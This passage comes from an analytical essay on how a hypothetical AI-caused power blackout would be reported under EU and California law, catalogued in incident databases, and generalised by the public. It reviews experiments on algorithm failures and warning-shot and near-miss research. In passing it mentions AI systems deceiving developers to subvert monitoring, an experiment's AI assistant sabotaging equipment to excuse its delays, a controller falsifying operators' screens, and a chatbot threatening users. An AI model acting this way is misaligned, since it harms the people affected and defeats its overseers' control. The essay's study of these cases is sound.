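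A regulator could avoid this result by treating the two programs as one system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives some support for this. It does not count systems as safety components if they are used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, where no aspect of safety is involved, but an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts regardless. A forecaster that can disconnect hospitals through a fixed rule arguably meets that description. The Service Desk excludes forecasters because other equipment handles safety, and that reason would no longer hold.

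None of this would matter for a blackout in the near future. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the main high-risk duties for infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Duties for AI embedded in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. McCann FitzGerald says that systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Many grid models are likely to be old enough to be exempt.

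### What the developers of frontier models must report

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties for the most capable, which it describes as posing systemic risk. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how providers can meet these duties. A provider that follows it sends a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how providers should divide the oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of systemic risk among their staff under the code. These rules do not cover a utility that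 trains a load forecaster.

The forecaster is also far too small. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Suppose a forecaster has a million parameters and makes a hundred passes over ten years of hourly data, or about 8.8 million training examples. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per example:

$$6 \times 10^{6} \times 8.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 5 \times 10^{13}$$

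That is about 200 billion times below the threshold. A forecaster a thousand times larger would still be nowhere near it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers above it must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers loss of control of a frontier model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces), if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly by a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

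California requires developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception need not have hurt anyone. A forecasting model that blacked out a region, however, might not have to be reported. This distinction is roughly right if the reports are used as evidence about frontier agents, because the deception would be more informative. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on the resulting harm.

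The blackout would still leave a substantial official record. In the United States, a utility must file an emergency report with the Department of Energy when it sheds at least 100 megawatts of load under its emergency procedures, and the 6,000-megawatt case is sixty times that threshold. The investigators who read such reports try to learn why the supply failed and how to prevent a repeat. They might find both the misplaced decimal and the operators' habit of trusting the software, but they would have no duty to tell the AI Office or California's emergency officials.

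The failure would probably be classed as a grid incident, and the people who assess frontier agents would learn of it from the news. This is mostly harmless if the cause is a local mistake. It matters more if investigators find a practice that utilities will repeat when they use AI agents, because no one is required to pass that finding on to the assessors.

One plausible exception is a shutdown caused by a flawed update script, as Voster suggested, if the utility's engineers had asked a frontier agent to write the script. Because the EU's definition includes indirect causes, the model's provider might then have to report the blackout to the AI Office if the harm was serious enough. The incident would then be officially recorded as involving a frontier model, even though the forecasting system had failed in the same way.

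### Incident databases and software that never learned

Public databases of AI incidents have broader criteria than these laws. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects harms and near harms from any field and reviews submissions before adding them. By September 2024 it held 759 incidents and more than 3,500 reports about them, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). It would very probably include a blackout that newspapers had blamed on AI.

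*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a paper by the database's editors, describes "AI incident" as a new and ambiguous term whose definition raises basic questions of semantics, values and law. The database has used a broad concept of AI that covers machines performing functions people usually associate with human intelligence, whether or not they use machine learning.

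That breadth explains one of the earliest entries, Incident 3, which covers the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had added the software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the aircraft's handling similar to that of older 737s. MCAS read the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from a single sensor. If the angle exceeded a set limit while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after the pilots had raised it.

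Boeing's engineers wrote the rules MCAS followed, and none of them were learned from data, so it would not count as AI under the Commission's inference test. Its repeated nose-down commands were part of the program, though an observer might see them as a machine resisting correction. The congressional committee that investigated the crashes treated MCAS as flight-control software and focused on Boeing's faulty assumptions about pilots and weak oversight by the aviation regulator. Those findings may be useful for understanding how companies and regulators handle automation, but the crashes are not evidence about what training produces.

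Incident 57 in the same database is Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from the mid-2010s to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Its central error was arithmetical. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose (the figures are invented) that someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gave them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden A$1,000 each time they claimed. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for debts calculated this way, and a Royal Commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

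Robodebt's averaging is even further from AI than MCAS is, and closely resembles the Commission's example of basic data processing. Scholars and officials have often used more exact labels. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in a 2021 article on the scheme, called it algorithmic decision-making, and the Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automation in government services. These labels still convey the useful point of the case, that officials let software make accusations without the checks staff had previously done. Calling Robodebt an AI failure wrongly attributes the fault to a machine's judgement, since the software made no judgements.

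The other large database, AIAAIC, includes "algorithmic" and "automation" incidents in its full name, so it could list both cases without calling either of them AI. Agarwal and Nene object to some of its other entries. They argue that smog from gas turbines at a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre didn't result from any AI application, and that a copyright lawsuit over training data may not meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident. The criticism is right if AIAAIC's total is meant to count failures of AI systems, but AIAAIC also sets out to record controversies and environmental damage. Its total, 1,009 incidents in September 2024, therefore shouldn't be used as a count of AI malfunctions.

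Agarwal works in India's communications ministry and Nene at an institute of its defence ministry. They propose a standard 30-field incident record and a taxonomy designed for telecommunications and energy. They found that neither of the two large databases had fields for an incident's cause, its severity or the software version. The AI Incident Database also had no basic field for the technology involved, though it hosts separate taxonomies that can supply some of this detail. Without such a field, a reader who counts incidents cannot easily separate those involving a regression model from those involving a frontier agent.

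Under the proposed taxonomy, the 6,000-megawatt blackout would count as a network disruption in a grid control centre. Its severity would be "moderate", which includes regional outages, because only nationwide outages and complete system failures rank as critical. The cause would be "AI misconfiguration", though the operators' inaction might fall under "human-related AI errors". The technology field would record that the system was a forecaster. This would be a clear improvement on a headline that said only "AI", but Agarwal and Nene don't test the taxonomy on a set of real incidents.

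The taxonomy is less useful for the incidents that matter most to frontier agent risk. The causes it lists are misconfiguration, maintenance errors, security vulnerabilities and human error, none of which covers specification gaming or deception. If a load-shedding controller learned to falsify the readings on its operators' screens, the person filing the report would probably have to enter it as a design flaw, under the same heading as an engineer's ordinary oversight. A researcher who later searched the database for signs of deception would have to find it in the written summary, which is limited to 250 words.

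## Experiments on how people generalise from one AI failure

Most people would learn of a blackout from a news story with few technical details, and would have to decide for themselves what it implied about other AI systems. Psychologists and economists have reproduced parts of this situation in experiments. Participants read about or watch a failure, then answer questions about another system, another task or AI in general. The results are evidence about whether people would change their views after a blackout, but not about whether the change would be justified.

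### From one algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, reported 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants in total. Their main finding, which they call algorithmic transference, is that people generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise one person's failure to other people.

In Study 1a, 205 people recruited online read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. She had received 56 hours of home care a week until the state recalculated her allowance and cut it to 32 hours without explanation. In half the copies an algorithm made the cut, and in the other half a person did. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate disability benefits for the state of Kentucky, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating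 was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

Study 1b used a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans. They read an article about errors in British welfare payments and answered a question about Social Security calculations in Arkansas. The averages were 4.81 for an algorithm and 4.30 for a person. Study 1c used 202 people who had trained or worked in computing and high technology. They read about false accusations of unemployment fraud in Michigan and judged the system in their own state. The averages were 5.30 for an algorithm and 4.78 for a person.

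The three studies found almost identical effect sizes, with Cohen's d values of 0.36, 0.35 and 0.34. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. With a d of 0.35, if one participant who read about an algorithm and one who read about a person were chosen at random, the first would give the higher rating roughly 60% of the time. The effect is real but modest, and participants with a technical background showed it too.

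In these three studies, no one rated Kentucky's algorithm without first reading about the failure in Arkansas, so the averages show what people believed after reading about a failure but not how much it changed their beliefs. Someone who had always thought algorithms were bad at calculating benefits would also have given a high rating.

Study 2 (N = 502) dealt with part of this problem. Longoni and colleagues first told everyone that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, which gave both groups the same starting point. The difference was larger than before (5.44 for an algorithm and 4.77 for a person, d = 0.55). Participants also rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this work were to one another. The average was much higher for algorithms (5.60) than for people (4.46).

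In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the total 0.67-point difference. The remaining 0.19 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms and got about ten answers right on average. Their scores made no detectable difference to how far they generalised. Longoni and colleagues caution that the test did not cover everyday experience with products such as Alexa and Siri.

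The mediation result is weaker than it looks because participants rated how similar algorithms are only after predicting whether the second algorithm would fail. Those who had just predicted a failure might have rated algorithms as alike to be consistent. Directly changing how similar participants believe algorithms are is a better test.

### What stops people generalising

In Study 3 (N = 403), Longoni and colleagues told half the participants that different states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. Without this information, the average was 5.28 for an algorithm and 4.39 for a person. With it, the averages were 4.64 and 4.45, which did not differ significantly. A general dislike of algorithms would not have disappeared so easily, so the result supports the similarity explanation.

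The experiment also suggests that a utility could limit the reaction to a blackout by explaining that its forecasting system has almost nothing in common with a chatbot. But such an explanation was unusually likely to work in the experiment. Participants read that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which nearly told them how to answer, and nobody contradicted it. After a real blackout, the same statement would come from a company with an obvious interest in making it, and critics would dispute it.

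Human oversight also removed the effect. In Study 5 (N = 304), participants read that an algorithm in Michigan had miscalculated disability benefits, and then judged a system in Ohio. An algorithm that would decide alone received an average rating of 5.39, while one that would assist a person who made the final decision received 4.30. Another group read about a human failure and gave a human decision-maker 4.60, which was not significantly different from 4.30.

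Study 5 had no condition in which the human overseer also failed, so its results may not carry over to a grid failure. Most grid software now has an operator between the model and the equipment, but that may not make people's reaction mild. The Michigan algorithm had worked without a person, and participants could reasonably think that adding one would help. In the invented 6,000-megawatt case, the operators were present and let the shedding continue for twenty minutes, so people who read about it would have much less reason to find oversight reassuring.

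The tendency to generalise also varies between people. Study 4 (N = 400) measured discomfort with new technology on a five-point scale and found a significant effect only among participants who scored above 3.17. The average score was 3.41, so a sizeable minority scored 3.17 or lower. A poll that reported only the average reaction to a blackout could therefore hide a split between people who generalised from it and people who did not.

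People's expectations of further failures also depend on what the story blames. In a study of 299 people, Longoni and colleagues presented the same miscalculation as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the likelihood that another algorithm would fail at 5.14 on average, compared with 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. A headline that blamed an algorithm would probably lead more readers to worry about other software than one that named only the utility.

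In all these studies, the second algorithm did much the same work as the first. The nearest equivalent would be a forecasting system at another utility, and there the generalisation may be sound, because two utilities might buy the same model from one vendor or test their updates equally badly. Longoni and colleagues also found effects on people's intentions. In one study of 201 people, nearly all of them parents, those who read about an algorithm's error were less willing to apply for family benefits in their own state than those who read about a person's error (d = 0.55). The equivalent after a blackout would be reluctance to let another utility automate its control room, which is weak evidence of how anyone views frontier agents.

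### From one assistant to AI in general

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked about a much wider group. Their participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, that did calculations and summarised information. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. The sabotage disrupted its colleagues' work before an important deadline, and many of them were scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded specialised software and nothing went wrong.

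Participants then rated how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were to behave immorally. One of the items was doing something illegal even if an authority figure had told them not to. This item is closer to frontier agent risk than a question about miscalculated benefits, because it concerns acting against people's wishes rather than making an error.

The AI in Study 1 (N = 720) was an unnamed chatbot. The average rating for chatbot assistants in general was 2.74 on a seven-point scale after the neutral story and 3.93 after the sabotage. For human assistants in general, the averages were 2.67 and 3.49. The increase was larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sabotage accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.13).

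In Study 2 (N = 684), the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The average rating for AIs was 2.51 after the neutral story and 3.61 after the sabotage. For humans it was 4.05 and 4.15, which were not significantly different. Partial eta squared was 0.06 for the overall effect of the sabotage and 0.04 for the interaction, which measures how much more the sabotage changed ratings of AIs than ratings of humans. Based on the standard errors that Manoli and colleagues reported, the increase for AIs was about 0.8 standard deviations. This is not comparable with the 0.35 in the benefits studies, which compare an algorithm with a person rather than sabotage with no sabotage.

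Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, because participants held one AI's misconduct against AIs in general but did not hold one human's misconduct against humans in general. Even after reading about the sabotage, though, participants on average thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

Participants also generalised only partially. In Study 1, sabotage raised the rating of the chatbot itself by 1.90 points and the rating of chatbots in general by 1.19, or 63% as much. In Study 2, it raised Ezal's rating by 2.79 points and the rating of all AIs by 1.10, or 39% as much. The lower percentage in Study 2 is consistent with judgements spreading less readily to a broader category. But Study 2 also changed other things, including the name and the request to rate both groups, so the two percentages don't measure how quickly the effect weakens as the category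 broadens.

Neither study included an unintended failure. The sabotaging assistant acted on purpose, deceived its employer and caused harm, while the neutral assistant did none of these, so it is impossible to tell which of the three changed people's minds. Some participants might have reacted the same way to an honest mistake that caused a missed deadline. A third version, in which the assistant installed the malicious software by accident and caused the same damage, would help to separate the effect of harm from the effect of intention.

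Until somebody runs that version of the experiment, the results apply poorly to Gartner's scenario, in which a model fails because of a misplaced decimal and does not invent an excuse. The results are a better guide to how people would react if investigators found that an AI controller had falsified its operators' screens.

Longoni and colleagues found more generalisation among algorithms than among people doing the same job, whereas Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference between chatbots and human assistants in Study 1. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see personal assistants as a narrow and fairly uniform group. That doesn't fully explain the difference, since people who calculate disability benefits for American states are a narrow group too. Some of the gap in the benefits studies may also have existed before participants read about a failure. Longoni and colleagues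 couldn't subtract any such earlier gap because, unlike Manoli and colleagues, they had no ratings from a neutral condition.

Experiments on blame vary the severity of an accident, but they don't measure whether people expect other AI systems to fail. Manoli and colleagues describe one by Hong, in which 248 participants read about a crash involving either a self-driving car or a human driver. Participants blamed the car more than the driver, and the gap was wider if the victim died. In another, by Stuart and Kneer, 513 participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a harmful decision. If people looked for a human to blame after a blackout, they would probably choose the utility or its managers, which would encourage them to dismiss the event as the failure of one badly run company. But they could blame the company and still believe that other AI systems were likely to fail.

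### Mistakes that look easy to avoid

People's reactions also depend on how stupid a mistake looks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied what they call human projection, the assumption that tasks people find easy are easy for AI as well. Their model expresses it as a weighted average:

$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

Here $\delta^{H}$ is how hard a task is for people, $\delta^{A}$ is how hard it is for the AI, and $\tilde{\delta}^{A}$ is how hard an observer believes it is for the AI. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 for an observer who does not project to 1 for one who judges the AI entirely by human standards.

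Projection matters because failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a good system fails 2% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while a poor system fails 20% and 80%. An observer who thinks the two are equally likely and sees a system fail an easy task should become about 91% confident that it is poor, because a poor system is 10 times as likely to fail such a task. For a hard task, a poor system is only 1.6 times as likely to fail, so the observer should be about 62% confident. This reasoning is correct if the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the AI. If they aren't, failing an "easy" task is much weaker evidence, and the observer should be much less than 91% confident.

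Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 school mathematics problems, which they gave to people and to an August 2023 version of ChatGPT that current models have long surpassed. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and the average person 67%. Another 911 participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and then revised their prediction. They lowered their expectations more if ChatGPT had failed a problem that was easy for people than if it had failed a hard one, even though ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard.

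A field experiment with parents and expectant parents gave similar results. Dreyfuss and Raux used real answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They paired reasonable misunderstandings with strange ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. In their illustration, someone asks which car seat to buy and receives advice either on where to install one, which is a reasonable misunderstanding, or on baby food, which is a strange one. The strange answers reduced people's belief in Dewey's performance 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot, or about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on behaviour is much less certain than the effect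 on beliefs.

This theory is hard to apply to a demand forecast, because it assumes that observers know $\delta^{H}$, and most people don't know how hard it is to forecast a region's electricity use. They would have to guess from the news coverage. A failure would sound inexcusable if reporters wrote that the software misjudged demand on an ordinary winter evening, and forgivable if they wrote that it did so during a once-in-a-generation storm, even if the two errors were equally large in megawatts. People would probably infer more from the first report, even though the cause could be a misplaced decimal, which would reveal nothing about the software's ability.

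People would rely less on journalists to interpret a railway failure. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier research in which people used their own eyesight to judge what an AI could see and distrusted detectors that missed objects in easy-looking images. Anyone can look at a photograph of a person standing on a track in daylight and decide that the system should have seen them, but nobody can judge a forecasting error that way from a load curve. If public reactions are driven by people projecting their own abilities onto AI, a detector's failure on a single clear photograph might damage the reputation of AI more than a forecasting error that affected far more people.

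More recent evidence gives less support to the theory. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw errors on the simplest diagrams ($0.23 on average) and those who saw errors on the most complex ($0.25).

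One reason may be that participants in this experiment saw ten results and a summary of the error rate, so they had less need to use difficulty as a clue. A member of the public would see one blackout, which is closer to the single result that Dreyfuss and Raux showed people before asking them to revise their prediction. But that can't be the full explanation, because Dreyfuss and Raux also had people delegate 60 tasks, with feedback after each, and still found signs of projection at the end.

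Before and after the task, Anthis and colleagues also asked participants how much they agreed with statements about AI in general, such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Agreement fell slightly more among participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams (a difference of 0.09 points, p = 0.036). The effect is tiny and was not among the main hypotheses, but it is a case of one tool's silly mistakes lowering expectations of AI as a whole.

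The other results concern generalisation from one task to another within a single system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. However, according to Dreyfuss and Raux, Vafa and colleagues found that people generalised a language model's performance from mathematics to physics but not to literature. A load forecaster has only one task, so people could generalise from it in this way only if they thought of "AI" as a single entity that both forecasts demand and writes code.

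People may be less likely to generalise from the failure of a forecasting model than from that of a chatbot. In their delegation experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave one group an AI with a name and a typing effect, and another group the same AI presented as a neutral "black box". The optimal choice was to use the AI for only one of two kinds of problem. In the first group 34% used it for both, compared with 15% in the second. The groups had only 59 and 58 members, but the difference suggests that people project less onto software that doesn't seem human. Forecasting models usually have no name or conversational manner.

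### Whether the label changes the reaction

Regulators and database editors disagree about which systems count as AI, and the public would hear whichever word a journalist chose. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the choice of word matters. In the first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model", with no other description. They then answered questions about properties such as how complex, controllable and human-like the thing was.

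In the second study, 622 people each read a short description of a decision at work, set in either a factory or a customer service centre. Within each setting, the descriptions differed only in whether a human manager or a system made the decision, and in which of six names the system was given. The factory system is close to a utility's maintenance model. It uses records of which components have worn out in the past, and assigns an employee to check a part before it causes a critical failure. Across the two studies, the system's name affected how people perceived its properties, such as complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

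So the label has some effect even if the system does the same thing. But Langer and colleagues described systems that were working normally, and trust in a working system is weak evidence of what people would infer from a failure. A label that suggests great ability might make a failure more surprising, but it might also make people more willing to excuse the failure if they assume the task was difficult.

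The benefits studies offer weak evidence on whether calling a failed system "AI" affects how people generalise from its failure. Most of them used only the word "algorithm", but in Study 5 Longoni and colleagues added that the method was "technically called 'artificial intelligence'". The gap between algorithm and person was 0.79 points there, close to the 0.67 in Study 2 and the 0.89 in the ordinary condition of Study 3, so the label didn't obviously add anything. Because these were separate studies with somewhat different stories, comparing them can't replace a direct test of the "not real AI" reaction, in which half the participants would read that a blackout was a failure of "AI" and the rest that the same blackout was a failure of "forecasting software".

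The rest of the description can matter as much as the label. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the United Kingdom different accounts of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Accounts that emphasised efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when accounts emphasised that officials could not understand the system, could not easily stop depending on it, or gave citizens no way to challenge it. These accounts stressed the structural risks of delegating decisions to AI rather than the breakdown of a particular system. If an inquiry found that a utility could not reconstruct what its model had done, trust might therefore fall by more than the length of the outage would suggest.

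### From a grid model to a frontier agent

None of these experiments shows participants the failure of a narrow system and then asks about frontier agents. Longoni and colleagues start from a relevant kind of failure but ask about a similar system. Manoli and colleagues ask about AIs in general but start from deliberate sabotage by an assistant that behaves more like an agent than a forecasting system. Concluding from the two results that a blackout would make people fear all AI requires assuming that people generalise as widely from an unintended error as from deliberate sabotage. Neither team tested that assumption.

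The experiments also measure two beliefs that could move in opposite directions. After a blackout, people might expect AI to make more mistakes, which is the belief that Longoni and colleagues and Dreyfuss and Raux measured. They might separately expect AI to act against people's wishes, which is closer to what Manoli and colleagues measured. Concern about frontier agents depends on the second belief and on believing that the agents are capable. Someone who concludes from a basic forecasting error that AI is incompetent might worry less about a capable agent with its own aims, because such an agent would seem further off. Someone else might conclude that companies install software they do not understand, and worry more. An average of the two responses could show no change.

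Of the two reactions to a blackout, the evidence favours generalisation to similar systems, at least when people hear that an algorithm was at fault, though simply telling them that the systems differ can stop it. Dismissal is harder to study because a correct response to many blackouts would look almost the same. In the earlier worked case, a blackout like the one in Gartner's scenario justified raising an estimate of frontier agent risk from 10% to 10.6%. If people's estimates typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, an experiment with 150 people in each group, the size of Longoni and colleagues' representative samples, would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to about 16.5%. That is enough to detect a strong overreaction, but researchers would need more than 17,000 people in each group to distinguish the justified rise of 0.6 points from no change.

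## Past accidents and how far views moved beyond the system that failed

Participants in the experiments read one short story and answered questions soon afterwards. After a real accident, people argue for months while companies defend themselves and investigators publish findings, and most people eventually stop paying attention. Past accidents can therefore show whether a change in views lasts and how far it spreads. They are harder to interpret than experiments because they have no control group and pollsters have seldom asked the right question shortly beforehand.

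### What makes an accident a signal

In "Perception of Risk" (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that an accident's effect on society depends less on the number of deaths than on its signal value, meaning how much it seems to reveal about future accidents. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb few beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand railways. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign that nobody fully controls the technology. Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, and signal value was highest for those that people both dreaded and thought poorly understood.

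A blackout caused by a forecasting model is hard to place on this scale because power cuts are familiar and AI is not. Slovic's account implies that the blackout will have little effect if people see it as a grid failure and a large effect if they see it as an AI failure, so the account can't be used to make a firm prediction until people have decided which technology failed.

AI governance researchers call an event a "warning shot" if it falls short of global catastrophe but makes a larger future danger noticeable. They have proposed several conditions for such an event to produce a useful response. It must come early enough to act on, be vivid, unfold quickly and surprise people. People must also attribute it to AI and want restraint afterwards, and somebody must have a workable policy ready.

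The blackout in Gartner's scenario would be sudden, and vivid to the people affected. The other conditions are more doubtful. Gartner has publicly predicted it, so specialists would not be very surprised. Afterwards, people would most likely demand better forecasting software, as in Bostrom's story of the driverless trucks, which would mean more AI.

Cyberattacks on infrastructure suggest that public attention depends more on visible disruption than on technical seriousness. In December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. The attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline did not reach the pipeline's controls, but it became a national story in the United States after the company stopped pumping and drivers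 queued for petrol.

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that warning shots will persuade the people who say they are waiting for one. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), he argues that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw, not something they observe, so a promise to worry after one doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Sydney could do neither, so people found the threats funny and made memes of them, and Microsoft patched the behaviour as a bug. People then saw each later case as more of the same.

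Gwern's argument depends partly on his definition of a warning shot as an event that does no harm, with anything harmful counted as a disaster. That part of the objection would not apply to a blackout that killed people. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, but people can do so by saying in advance which incidents would change their views and by how much, as the forecaster in the worked cases did.

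Explaining incidents away one at a time can also be a mistake in arithmetic. Suppose ten incidents each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for frontier agent risk. Someone who starts at 10% and considers any one of them alone should move to 11.8%, which is easy to round down to no change. If the incidents are independent, however, the ratios multiply:

$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

The estimate should then reach about 41%. Ten blackouts caused by one vendor's faulty update would not be independent, so together they should count for little more than one. If each incident has a likelihood ratio of 1, as a failure caused by a misplaced decimal roughly does, even a hundred of them should leave the estimate unchanged. Gwern's complaint is therefore fairer when people dismiss a series of threatening chatbots than when they dismiss a series of grid failures with unrelated local causes.

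### Near misses

Gwern's worry resembles a finding from research on near misses in hurricanes and space missions. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not, largely by luck. In their 2008 paper, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, nearly failed or failed. Participants rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the manager of the success, and rated the manager of the failure significantly differently from both.

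In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Similarly, a forecaster could keep their estimate of the risk from frontier agents at 10% after a narrowly averted blackout and still feel less urgency about it.

Hurricane studies found a similar pattern in decisions about protection. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) describes two experiments. In one, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 MBA students and other volunteers imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to insure it against floods. One group heard nothing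 about earlier storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and the third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People with near-miss experience did less to protect themselves, and Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that this was true of professional risk experts as well as the public. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 33 people, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 30 percentage points in the share who bought insurance.

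The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with three cases: a household threatened by a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise threatened by a hurricane, and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers. Dillon calls this a resilient near miss in *Close encounters*. People are more likely to protect themselves after a vulnerable near miss, which they see as a disaster that almost happened.

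*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) reports two more experiments in which Dillon and Tinsley looked for the reason. People who heard about a harmless near miss took less protective action than people who heard nothing or who heard about a near miss with some visible damage. General willingness to take risks was the same in every group, but optimism differed and statistically accounted for at least part of the effect.

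Some reassurance after a near miss is reasonable. In an invented example, a homeowner thinks a storm in the area has either a 10% or a 40% chance of flooding the house and considers the two equally likely, which averages to 25%. That estimate should fall to 22% after one storm that does no damage, and to about 17% after three. But if a meteorologist has already established that the chance is 25%, three harmless storms shouldn't lower it at all. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of Bayesian updating as an explanation for their results, but it doesn't explain why some people feel safer without changing their estimate of the probability.

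The effect also isn't universal. Dillon's own summary mentions a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm played only a minor role in whether they evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an AIHA article for workplace-safety professionals, therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the research on near-miss perception "unequivocal" and says people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

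Organisations can also notice more of their near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that researchers used records of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010 and found that recognition of near misses rose when leaders stressed a project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

Power grids produce many events that could count as near misses. PJM's under-forecast of about 10% during Winter Storm Elliott could be one, although spare generation, not luck, kept the power on. People who heard about it would probably conclude that the grid is resilient. A blackout that ended within an hour might lead many people to the same conclusion, even though it did some harm. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar reaction after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, where residents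 who had suffered little damage in the first shock tended to expect little harm from later threats.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

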